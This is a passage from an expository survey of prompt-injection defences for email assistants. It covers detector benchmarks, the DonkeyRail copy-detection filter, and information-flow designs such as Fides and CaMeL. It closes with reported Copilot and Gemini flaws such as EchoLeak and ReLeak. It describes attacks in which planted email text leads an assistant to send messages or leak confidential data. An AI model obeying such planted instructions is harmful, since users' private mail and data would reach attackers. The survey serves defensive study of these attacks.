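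All the attacks had nearly the same goal, which was to make the assistant send an email. The contest therefore provides little evidence about instructions that make an assistant hide a message or misquote a price.

### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used the contest's two phases to test whether a detector trained on earlier attacks recognises later ones. They trained simple text classifiers to predict which submissions would escape the contest's defences. The F1 score was 0.82 when the data was split at random, but 0.46 when the classifier was trained on Phase 1 and tested on Phase 2. For predicting which emails would succeed completely, the score fell from 0.17 to zero. A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and the test data, so it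 measures recognition of familiar attacks more than of new ones.

Hashmi and colleagues also found that later steps in an attack were easier to predict. Once the assistant had tried to send a message, their model predicted whether the message had the attacker's chosen address with an F1 score of 0.94, even across phases. But simply predicting that address every time would have scored about 0.91 in Phase 1, because about 84% of such messages there had it.

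Liu compared detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with hidden instructions. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The table shows each detector's recall when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
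| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, was nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data explains much of the gap, because it includes 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA covers only attack strings absent from that data, but they came from the same generator as the ones it trained on and appeared in similar texts. The figure was 97.9% with the other half of BIPIA's attacks included, some of which PIGuard had trained on. Horizon-Labs shares no data with any of the three benchmarks in Liu's audit. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, the same form attacks take in AgentDojo and τ-bench.

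The judges in Liu's comparison did much worse than the judge in the contest. Liu used small models, limited them to a 1% false positive rate, and asked them mainly about unwanted actions, while the contest's judge flagged 5% of the Enron mail. A recall figure for a model judge therefore means little without the model, its prompt and its false positive rate.

False positives also depend on the form of the text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails that Liu presented as plain prose, but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo records and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. An email assistant may pass a message to the detector as a record with named fields for sender, date and body, or as a web page full of formatting. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its recall at the default threshold. But when the threshold was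 set back to 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

Filters can also mistake harmless text about instructions or security for an attack. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on the contest emails and BIPIA, then tested it on NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks. The detector flagged 65.2% of them. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%, while the F1 score on BIPIA fell from 0.77 to 0.73. A mailbox owner could try adding her own security bulletins and technical instructions to the training data. The rate may be higher than 0.6% on other mail, though, because the training data and the test both drew on NotInject.

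The full system combines several text classifiers with a check for whether an email requests something the user did not. In a lenient configuration, it caught every attack in a collection from NVIDIA but flagged 27.7% of the NotInject texts. In a strict configuration, it flagged only 2.1% of those texts but caught just 2.3% of the NVIDIA attacks. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge without special training, flagged 1.5% of the NotInject texts and caught 75.2% of the NVIDIA attacks. It required a model call for each message.

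### A filter that looks for copied text

All these detectors look for signs of an attack in what the assistant reads. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) proposed comparing the assistant's draft reply with the messages it retrieved. They wanted to stop hostile emails that spread when an assistant repeats the planted instructions in its reply and the recipient's assistant then reads them. Such a reply has to contain some of the hostile email, so their guardrail, Virtual Donkey, warns the user when a draft closely resembles a retrieved message. They chose this method partly because it is fast and needs no extra call to a language model.

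Virtual Donkey compares the draft with each message using three standard measures of overlap, all between 0 and 1. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR matches individual words, including different forms of the same word, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered. The filter keeps the highest value of each measure and combines them into one score. Xiao gives the weights for DonkeyRail, the public version that Cohen and colleagues released later. Rounded, they are

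*z* = −7.57 + 8.43 × BLEU − 3.16 × ROUGE-L + 18.38 × METEOR,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The filter raises an alert when the score reaches 0.5, which happens when *z* is at least 0. A draft with no overlap has a *z* of −7.57 and a score of about 0.0005. An exact copy has a value of about 1 on every measure, so *z* is about 16 and the score is almost exactly 1. The formula has no term for whether the user asked for the copy.

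To train and test their filter, Virtual Donkey, Cohen and colleagues built small mailboxes for 100 Enron employees and had a model answer emails with and without a hostile message among the ten in its prompt. At a threshold chosen to catch every attack (a recall of 1.0), the filter had a false positive rate of 1.5%, or about one false alarm per 66 harmless drafts. The paper's appendix reports results for different attacks and mail.

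| Test | Recall, default threshold | False positives, default threshold | False positives, threshold set for full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Three attacks with other goals, Enron mail | 99.3–100% | 1.2–1.6% | 0.6–87.7% |
| Attacks with other wording, Enron mail | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original attack, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

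At the default threshold, the filter performed well against new attacks on Enron mail. It did worse on Clinton's published emails, where it flagged about one harmless draft in eight. That test searched a single archive of 1,500 emails, which is closer to a long-used mailbox than the 100 messages per employee in the training data. In four of the five new tests, the threshold that caught every attack also flagged between about half and nearly nine tenths of harmless drafts.

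Cohen and colleagues did not test Virtual Donkey against attackers who adapt to it, and they describe it as a way to make attacks harder. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen (2025) summarises a later, peer-reviewed version of the work, which compares guardrails at several layers and discusses their trade-offs.

### The re-test of DonkeyRail

Xiao's re-test measured whether an assistant's reply passed an instruction on to later assistants. An email assistant's synthetic mail contained a harmless test instruction to do a small calculation. The assistant's reply went to a second assistant, whose reply went to a third. Each assistant had a new number to work with, so copying an old answer could not count as following the instruction. Xiao called the first reply "functional" if both later assistants did the calculation. In a real attack, such a reply would be the harmful output a filter has to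 catch.

Xiao ran 72 versions of the test on each of two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. Luna produced 19 functional replies and Sol produced none. DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19, a recall of 58% (95% interval: 35% to 77%). It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by Luna and 98 of 192 by Sol.

| Legitimate task (48 replies per model) | Luna: completed | Luna: flagged | Sol: completed | Sol: flagged |
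|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Paraphrase a record | 44 | 2 | 47 | 2 |
| Quote a record exactly | 22 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
| Reuse a template | 8 | 31 | 46 | 48 |

Every quotation or template that either model reproduced in full caused an alert. Blocking flagged replies would have cut Luna's completed tasks from 122 to 90 and Sol's from 188 to 93. Sol, the more capable model, would have lost more because it copied more accurately. These losses are hypothetical because Virtual Donkey was designed to warn the user and let her decide.

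Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks required copying. If only one legitimate draft in twenty did, the alert rates in the table imply that the filter would flag about 5.5% of Luna's legitimate drafts and 7% of Sol's, compared with 36% and 51% in the experiment. The alerts would still mostly affect people who paste standard clauses, repeat delivery terms or quote clients' own words back to them.

Xiao then tried to reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. Xiao chose the new threshold using a separate set of 192 legitimate replies per model, and it flagged none of them. On the test replies, which used new request templates and record formats, it flagged 15 of Luna's and 69 of Sol's, and it caught only one of the 19 functional replies.

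One reason is that the scores overlapped, with requested copies scoring so high that a threshold above them was also above nearly all the functional replies. The other is that the threshold was fitted to the replies used to set it, and replies from different templates scored differently. An earlier run, in which the calibration and test replies shared templates, supports the second explanation. The recalibrated threshold produced no false alarms in that run, but it also caught none of the 13 functional replies.

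Xiao also found a mistake in how the public code calculated its published results. At a threshold of 0.5, the code estimated error rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting the flagged items. For one simple version of the filter, the reported false positive rate was 50.0%, but the true rate was 1.5%. For the version in the re-test, the correction lowers the rate only from 2.2% to 1.9%, so the poor results there have another cause.

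The re-test is a single-author preprint that used synthetic mail, one kind of instruction and only 19 functional replies. It also passed each reply straight to the next assistant, whereas a search would first have to retrieve a real reply. It is good evidence that requested copying triggers the filter, as the formula implies, but weaker evidence about how often the filter would miss a real attack.

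### The label behind the score

The original test and the re-test also used different definitions of a hit. Cohen and colleagues labelled a reply as hostile when the hostile message had been in the prompt. In the stored test data that Xiao examined, the labels exactly matched whether the reply contained a fixed phrase from the original attack. That phrase is a proxy for what matters, which is whether the reply makes another assistant act. A filter that measures copying will do well when the correct label depends on a copied phrase.

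The AUC, a common measure of how well a filter ranks replies, is the probability that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Measured against the phrase, DonkeyRail's AUC was 0.998. Xiao proves that even a perfect AUC against a proxy guarantees nothing about the real target.

In the proof, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is "hostile" for every score above ½. The AUC against the proxy is then 1. Now let the true label agree with the proxy with probability *a* and be the opposite otherwise, whatever the exact score. A random harmful reply comes from the upper half with probability *a*, and a random harmless one comes from the lower half with probability *a*. If both are true, the harmful reply scores higher. If the two replies come from the same half, it scores higher half the time.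 The AUC against the true label is therefore

*a*² + ½*a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)*a* = *a*.

If the proxy is right 60% of the time, the filter's real AUC is 0.6, even though its benchmark score is perfect. Good benchmark results can still transfer. Xiao also shows that the two AUCs must be close if the scores of harmful replies have nearly the same distribution under the proxy and true labels, and the scores of harmless replies do too. Testing whether these conditions hold requires data.

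DonkeyRail separated functional replies from legitimate ones with an AUC of 0.64 in the main run and 0.41 in the earlier one, where legitimate replies tended to score higher than functional ones. The drop from 0.998 can't be attributed entirely to the proxy, because the models, mail and attacks also changed. LLMail-Inject avoids much of this problem by recording whether the assistant tried to send the message.

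A researcher would need one set of replies with both labels to isolate the proxy's effect. There is no record of what a later assistant did with the old DonkeyRail replies. None of the 144 replies Luna wrote to the test instruction across Xiao's two runs contains the phrase.

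## Designs that restrict what the assistant can read and do

Because a persistent attacker may get past even a good detector, some researchers have stopped relying on detection. They assume that hostile text will reach the assistant, and they limit which messages can influence a draft and which actions a stranger's words can trigger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an assistant has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. These designs depend on facts that can't be determined from a message's wording, such as who received it and who asked for the action.

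### Using only what every recipient may read

The recipient rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, called participant-aware access control, has to hold for every message in the prompt at once. For messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the condition is

*P* ⊆ *A*(*m*₁) ∩ *A*(*m*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*m*ₙ),

where *P* is the user and all recipients, and *A*(*m*) is the set of people who may read message *m*.

In Alice's reply to Bob, *P* is {Alice, Bob}. The current contract and last year's price pass the check together, but adding the manager's email approving €19,500 shrinks the intersection to {Alice}, so the three sources fail together.

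The rule guarantees that no recipient learns anything from a message they are not allowed to read, even if a planted instruction succeeds. This holds only if the access lists are correct and current, and it does not cover any message that Alice agrees to release.

Bhatt and colleagues do not estimate how many useful messages the rule would withhold from email replies. The related rule in Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's product for training models on company data, illustrates the trade-off. When an administrator names the people who will use a model, the software selects only documents that all of them may read. A model for the whole firm can therefore learn only from documents open to everyone, and a model trained on more sensitive material can serve fewer people. For a reply to an outsider such as Bob, there may be no permissible trained model, in which case the assistant has to use a general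 one.

### Labels that follow the text

Participant-aware control needs the list of recipients before the model starts, whereas Fides, a research system from Microsoft, runs its check when the assistant is about to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fides gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and the other lists the people who may read it. When data is made from several sources, a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Alice, Bob and Charlie may read one message, and Bob, Charlie and Dana may read another, only Bob and Charlie may read a summary of both.

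Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her three latest emails and tells the assistant to send it to her manager.

1. A planning model reads her request and calls the mail tool.
2. The software stores the text of the emails under variable names and shows the planner only the names, because the text is less trusted than Alice's request.
3. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. The software stores the summary under a new name, with the combined labels.
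4. The planner asks to send the stored summary to the manager. The software checks the labels and then either sends the message or blocks it.

The check can apply two rules. The trust rule permits an action with real consequences only if the action is based on trusted text. The reader rule permits sending a message *d* to recipients *R* only if every recipient is allowed to read it (*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)).

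An organisation can relax the trust rule so that it covers the decision to send and the address, but not the body of the message. Bob's email could then never cause the assistant to write to a stranger. But because Alice has asked for a reply to Bob, the trust rule would allow one even if it contained a confidential figure, and only the reader rule would block it.

Some requests depend on what a message contains, such as "If anyone has asked for a meeting, add it to my calendar." Fides can restrict the separate model to a yes or no and show the planner only that answer. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer, but it could not use a yes or no to pass instructions to the planner.

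If the labels are correct, and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, the assistant can take only actions that satisfy the rules. This guarantee covers only direct flows of information. Someone who sees the assistant's actions may still infer, for instance, that a confidential email led to a particular invitation. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant had read something confidential.

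In tests on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic assistant without any rules. With the rules, none succeeded against either the basic assistant or Fides. The rules therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables mainly recover some of the usefulness that the rules remove. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Basic, no rules | Basic with rules | Fides with rules |
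|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected assistant. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead over the basic assistant with rules grew from 8 points to 16. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids. The equivalent request in email is "Do what Bob asks." The extra model calls also add delay and computing cost, which Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce.

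### A program written before the mail is read

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that fixes the assistant's plan before it opens any untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's reply, the program might look like this invented example:

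```
question = latest_email(sender="Bob")
price = search_mail("renewal price", sender="manager")
draft = reader_model("Answer the question", question, price)
send_email(to="Bob", body=draft)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The "reader model" can process text but has no tools. Bob's email can therefore change the contents of `draft`, but it can't add a fifth line or replace the address in the fourth. The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these tags and allows or refuses the call.

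This protects the sequence of actions, a property known as control-flow integrity. It assumes that Alice's request is honest and that the program does what she wants. CaMeL is stricter than Fides in one respect. The planner in Fides can read a stored message, but can then no longer take certain actions. In CaMeL, retrieved text can only affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

An assistant that follows a fixed plan can still send an unsafe reply. Bhatt and colleagues point out that their own attack would still work, because reading Bob's email, searching the mailbox and answering him are all legitimate steps. They add that concealed information can subvert CaMeL's policies. That objection is good against a policy that inspects wording, but weaker against one that compares reader tags. A draft made from a confidential revenue report inherits the report's reader tags however the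 model phrases the figure, so such a policy would block sending it to Bob. It would also block the approved price, for the same reason that participant-aware control does.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested the fixed plan without such policies. They ran five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent passes work to several specialised ones, such as email and calendar agents. Across 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model.

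All the attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent put untrusted text into a request to another, and the receiving agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. In a separate demonstration, the same flaw let planted text make a group of three protected agents send job applicants' details to an outside address. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes retrieved text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

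On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it has not seen. The tasks did not involve a personal mailbox, so these figures are a better guide to how the loss changes with stronger models than to how large it would be for email.

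CaMeL writes its program in advance, so the program can be checked before it runs. CaMeLoT does this by mapping every path the program could take and testing the map against rules about order, such as "send no email until the user has confirmed it". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again, which wastes little because no tool has run yet. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

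Another follow-up, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), tested a related design on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some classes of task require developers to relax such protections.

### Choosing a design for an email and calendar assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these ideas to an assistant that can search a user's mail and calendar and send, move or delete messages. The table summarises their assessment, which is based on reasoning about the design rather than on measurements.

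| Design | What planted text cannot do | What it may still do | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confirms each consequential action | Act without approval | Conceal something in a draft that the user approves | Small on a desktop, larger by voice |
| The assistant fixes a plan or program first | Add actions or change their order | Influence search terms, recipients or the body of a message | Small if the plan is flexible enough |
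| A model without tools processes untrusted text | Give orders to the model that has tools | Alter the draft | Small for most requests |

Even simple requests need a plan with some flexibility. For "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", the assistant doesn't know in advance how many messages it will send or to whom, so the plan has to include a step that finds the collaborators and a loop that writes to each one. If the assistant finds them by counting recent emails, someone who sends enough mail might get onto the list without planting any instructions.

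Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss because the order of actions in an email assistant should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. The task counts from the Fides study partly support this. Costa and colleagues judged that the assistant could settle the sequence of actions in advance for 95% of tasks in the email, calendar and files group, compared with about 57% in the banking and Slack groups. Even in the email group, the completion rate for Fides with its rules was 16 percentage points lower than for the unprotected assistant, so a task can have a predictable sequence and still be hard for a model to complete through hidden variables. People also use mailboxes as to-do lists, and the assistant cannot settle the sequence for a request such as "Deal with this morning's messages" until it has read them.

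### When email has no list of permitted readers

Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers because there is no access list to consult. This is reasonable for a single message but very restrictive when a reply draws on more than one conversation.

Suppose the warehouse emails Alice a delivery date and Bob asks her when his order will arrive. Alice and the warehouse may read the first message, and Alice and Bob may read the second, so only Alice may read a text based on both. The reader rule would stop her assistant from telling Bob the date, although passing on such dates is part of her job. The rule does no harm when Alice asks when Bob's order will arrive, because she is the only reader of the answer. It will interfere mostly with drafts to other people, especially those that combine information from different correspondents, which are the drafts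 an assistant is most useful for.

An organisation can reduce this burden with default policies. For instance, it might mark delivery notices as open to the client named in them, and company-wide announcements as open to all staff. Somebody has to write and maintain these defaults, and a default for a whole category will be wrong for some of its messages. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier clears it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, since the label is then only as reliable as the classifier.

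More precise labels would help in other cases. If the assistant retrieves ten messages but the draft depends on only three, the other seven don't need to restrict who may read the draft. Costa and colleagues describe research on identifying the messages that influenced an answer and generating the answer again from those alone. This would free a draft from the restrictions of an irrelevant confidential message, but it wouldn't release the delivery date, which the reply needs.

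Fides can also let the user's decision override the reader rule. If everything that influenced a message is trusted, the system may assume that the user meant to share the information. Alice's request "Tell Bob his order arrives on the 14th" clearly qualifies, because she supplied both the fact and the recipient. "Reply to Bob" is harder, because the reply depends on Bob's email, which is untrusted, and Alice has not said what she is willing to disclose. The assistant therefore has to ask her.

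### How often to ask, and whether anyone reads the question

Some current products often ask the user to approve actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can use read-only tools by itself in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code but needs approval for other tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a fair comparison of protected and unprotected assistants should count these approvals. Earlier studies compared protected assistants that could not ask for approval with unprotected ones that acted without asking, which made the protected ones appear worse than they would be in practice.

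Kolluri and colleagues therefore report the share of tasks that an assistant completes with at most *k* approvals per task. At *k* = 0 the assistant must work without any approvals, and with no limit on *k* the figure measures only its ability to do the task. They also count the approvals needed across all completed tasks. Their system, Prudentia, is built on Fides but gives the planner the rules that apply, so it can look for a route that needs no approval. The results below are for AgentDojo with o3-mini.

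| Assistant | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when the labels break a rule | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia's gain over Fides was larger with o4-mini. Fides completed 75.7% of tasks with 36.8 approvals, or about one for every two completed tasks. Prudentia completed 73.2% with 19.2 approvals, or about one for every four. For someone whose assistant completes twenty such tasks a day, that would mean about five interruptions instead of ten. On a separate set of simple browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and took about as many steps as an unprotected assistant.

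Prudentia avoids some approvals by letting the user approve a source instead of each action. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the assistant do them all. But if she misjudges the email, that one approval removes the protection from everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket approval for confidential data, because whether it is right to share something often depends on the situation. The user approves messages that would share such data one at a time.

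Asking about the source also means that Alice doesn't have to spot confidential figures in the reply to Bob. She might miss one hidden in a finished draft, but the recipient rule would trigger a prompt before the model had read the revenue report, and that prompt could name the report and the recipient.

These designs do not help if the user approves prompts without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016 for the claim that frequent prompts make people less careful, but both predate assistants of this kind, and they did not test the effect themselves. Their prompt counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user would approve each necessary action. Their claim that no attack succeeds assumes that she would refuse each harmful one. The table therefore shows how many questions the assistant would ask, but not how well people would answer them. Someone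 might plausibly read five prompts a day more carefully than ten, but no result here establishes this. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that prompts show where the data came from and how the system has labelled it, but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

Some mistakes would trigger no prompt. For example, the assistant could quote last year's price of €18,000 to Bob without breaking any rule in these designs. A program that searches for a renewal price may legitimately retrieve that offer. Alice sent it and Bob has already read it, so the source is trusted and every reader is permitted. The "trusted" label means only that an attacker is unlikely to have written the text. The assistant could likewise repeat an insult that Alice once sent Bob, or a colleague's honest error in a message that both of them received.

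## Filter failures reported in deployed assistants

A filter protects only the messages that the software passes through it. Researchers make sure that every test message reaches the filter, but a deployed assistant may let some bypass it. This happened in early 2026, when Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential" although administrators had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to exclude them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

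### Confidential mail in two folders

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued an advisory to customers on 3 February. On 10 February, it announced that it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by 24 February. The public learned of the fault on 18 February from the news site Bleeping Computer, according to CPO Magazine.

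The fault seems to have affected only two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. An assistant checks the replies in Sent Items to find out what its user has promised, and Drafts may contain an offer the user decided not to make. Other people's words were probably exposed to Copilot too. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the threads they answer.

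After the fix reached its own systems, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it "Confidential", and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The publication questioned Microsoft's software testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder seems easy to check.

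Microsoft blamed the Copilot fault on a "code issue" and has not explained it further. When the fault began is also unclear. Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, treats 21 January as the start, but that is only the date of the first customer reports. Office 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report on whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. The DLP rule for labelled email entered preview in June 2025, so the fault could have lasted from about three weeks to eight months.

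Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected. Knutsson notes that Microsoft classed it as an advisory, which usually signals limited scope. Customers pay for about 15 million Copilot seats, but that figure is a poor measure of exposure, because the fault affected only organisations that used both the labels and the rule, and only when a user's question matched a labelled message.

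A notice about the Copilot Chat fault appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England, part of Britain's public health service. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, cites a BBC report in which the NHS said that only the people who wrote the processed messages could see them and that the fault had not exposed patient data.

### Permission for the user and permission for the assistant

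Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected messages.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts that users saw only what they were allowed to see, but considers this beside the point because the organisations had not authorised the AI to process the messages. Office 365 for IT Pros similarly says that exposing drafts to Copilot may matter less, since they are personal to the user, but that Copilot should still have obeyed the policy.

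Both positions can be true because they concern different permissions. Alice may open a confidential email in her Sent Items because she wrote it, but the DLP rule forbids Copilot to use it to answer her. Copilot broke that rule without giving anyone access to a message they couldn't already open. Microsoft's claim that its policies "remained intact" is correct if it means that the administrators' settings had not changed, but not if it means that the software enforced them in every folder.

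The DLP rule serves a purpose even when the user already knows the secret. If Copilot had summarised Alice's confidential draft offer and she had pasted the summary into her reply to Bob, he would have learned something he had no right to know. None of these accounts describes such a leak, but Microsoft's assurance doesn't rule one out, because it concerns what Copilot showed its users, not what they did with the text afterwards.

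### Flaws that an outsider could have used

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Unlike CW1226324, EchoLeak required an attacker. A single email from an outsider could cause data to leave Copilot despite several layers of filtering. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known exploitation.

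In June 2026, Varonis researchers disclosed another critical Copilot flaw, SearchLeak. It could have exposed a user's mail and files, and Microsoft has fixed it, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

The team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more flaws on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that any of them could have let an attacker's email extract emails, documents and financial information the victim could access, without the victim opening the email or approving anything. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection did not stop the researchers' attacks. Microsoft patched one flaw on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft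 rated the first flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity, but the public records for the other two had no details when the article appeared.

The Cato researchers concluded that there had been too little progress. ReLeak shows that repairing EchoLeak left other ways to cause the same harm. It is weaker evidence about whether Copilot had become harder to attack, because the team used AI agents to search for flaws, and a more intensive search can find more of them even in a product that has improved. Measuring progress would require knowing how many attempts failed, or repeating the same search on an older version.

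TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes a comparable flaw in Google's Gemini, found by Miggo Security and reported in January 2026. An outsider's calendar invitation could lead Gemini to expose details of the user's private meetings, which the attacker could then read in many company calendars. Miggo confirmed that a mitigation was in place. Invitations usually arrive by email, but the assistant may read them later from the calendar, so a filter that checks only messages retrieved from the mailbox could miss them.

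### Wrong verdicts and missing checks

Business of Tech (2026), a publication for companies that manage other firms' IT, argues that EchoLeak and CW1226324 both happened because Copilot combines material across permission boundaries without an enforcement layer built for AI. That description fits CW1226324 poorly, because the user could already open the messages and the DLP rule was an enforcement layer built for AI. The rule failed to exclude labelled messages in two folders, even though doing so required no judgement about their contents. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, existing protections did not stop hostile text.

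The difference affects what a filter's test results mean. Suppose that a filter runs on a share *c* of the messages it should flag, and has recall *R* on those. Its recall over the whole mailbox is then

overall recall = *c* × *R*.

If 40% of a user's confidential messages are in Sent Items and Drafts, a label check that skips those folders but works perfectly elsewhere catches only 60% of them. Laboratory detection rates measure how well a filter works on the items it checks, because researchers put every test item through it. They therefore could not have predicted CW1226324, in which the label check missed messages in those folders.

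A missing label check is much easier to find than a gap in a detector of hostile text. A label check should give the same result every time, so an administrator can test it by putting one labelled message in each folder and asking the assistant about it, as Office 365 for IT Pros did with Project Bunny. Repeating the test after software updates would catch many new faults of this kind. A detector needs longer testing because it may block one wording of an instruction and miss another.

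In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Banerjee (2026) asked how vulnerable Microsoft's protections were if a code issue could undo them. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, answered that nothing can protect data from code changes, whether intentional or not. That answer is too pessimistic about encryption, because Copilot can't read a message if Microsoft lacks the key, even when a label check is skipped. But Copilot then can't use the message for legitimate requests either.

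Business of Tech's criticism of the lack of a second line of defence is better supported. It says that no security tool flagged the labelling fault and that customers were the first to report it. An output filter that compared answers with labelled messages might have caught some of the disclosures. The 2025 preview of the rule also gave administrators no alerts, audit records or way to simulate a policy, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).

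Software can also leave messages unchecked when it is working as designed. Microsoft's DLP rule does not cover email from before 2025 in any folder. In a long-established mailbox, this exclusion could leave more confidential messages unfiltered than the CW1226324 fault did.

A label without a DLP rule may offer even less protection. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a news digest, quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that content a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office applications can remain available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat. An employee who marks an email "Confidential" has little reason to suspect that the label's effect depends on which application a colleague uses to ask Copilot a question.

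Microsoft has since widened some of its controls, announcing in February 2026 that DLP rules would cover labelled Office files wherever they were stored (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). The newer rule against outside email is off by default (Asböck, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, 2026). An organisation that never turns it on gets no protection from it, and nobody will report an incident, because the software is working as documented.

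### What incident reports cannot show

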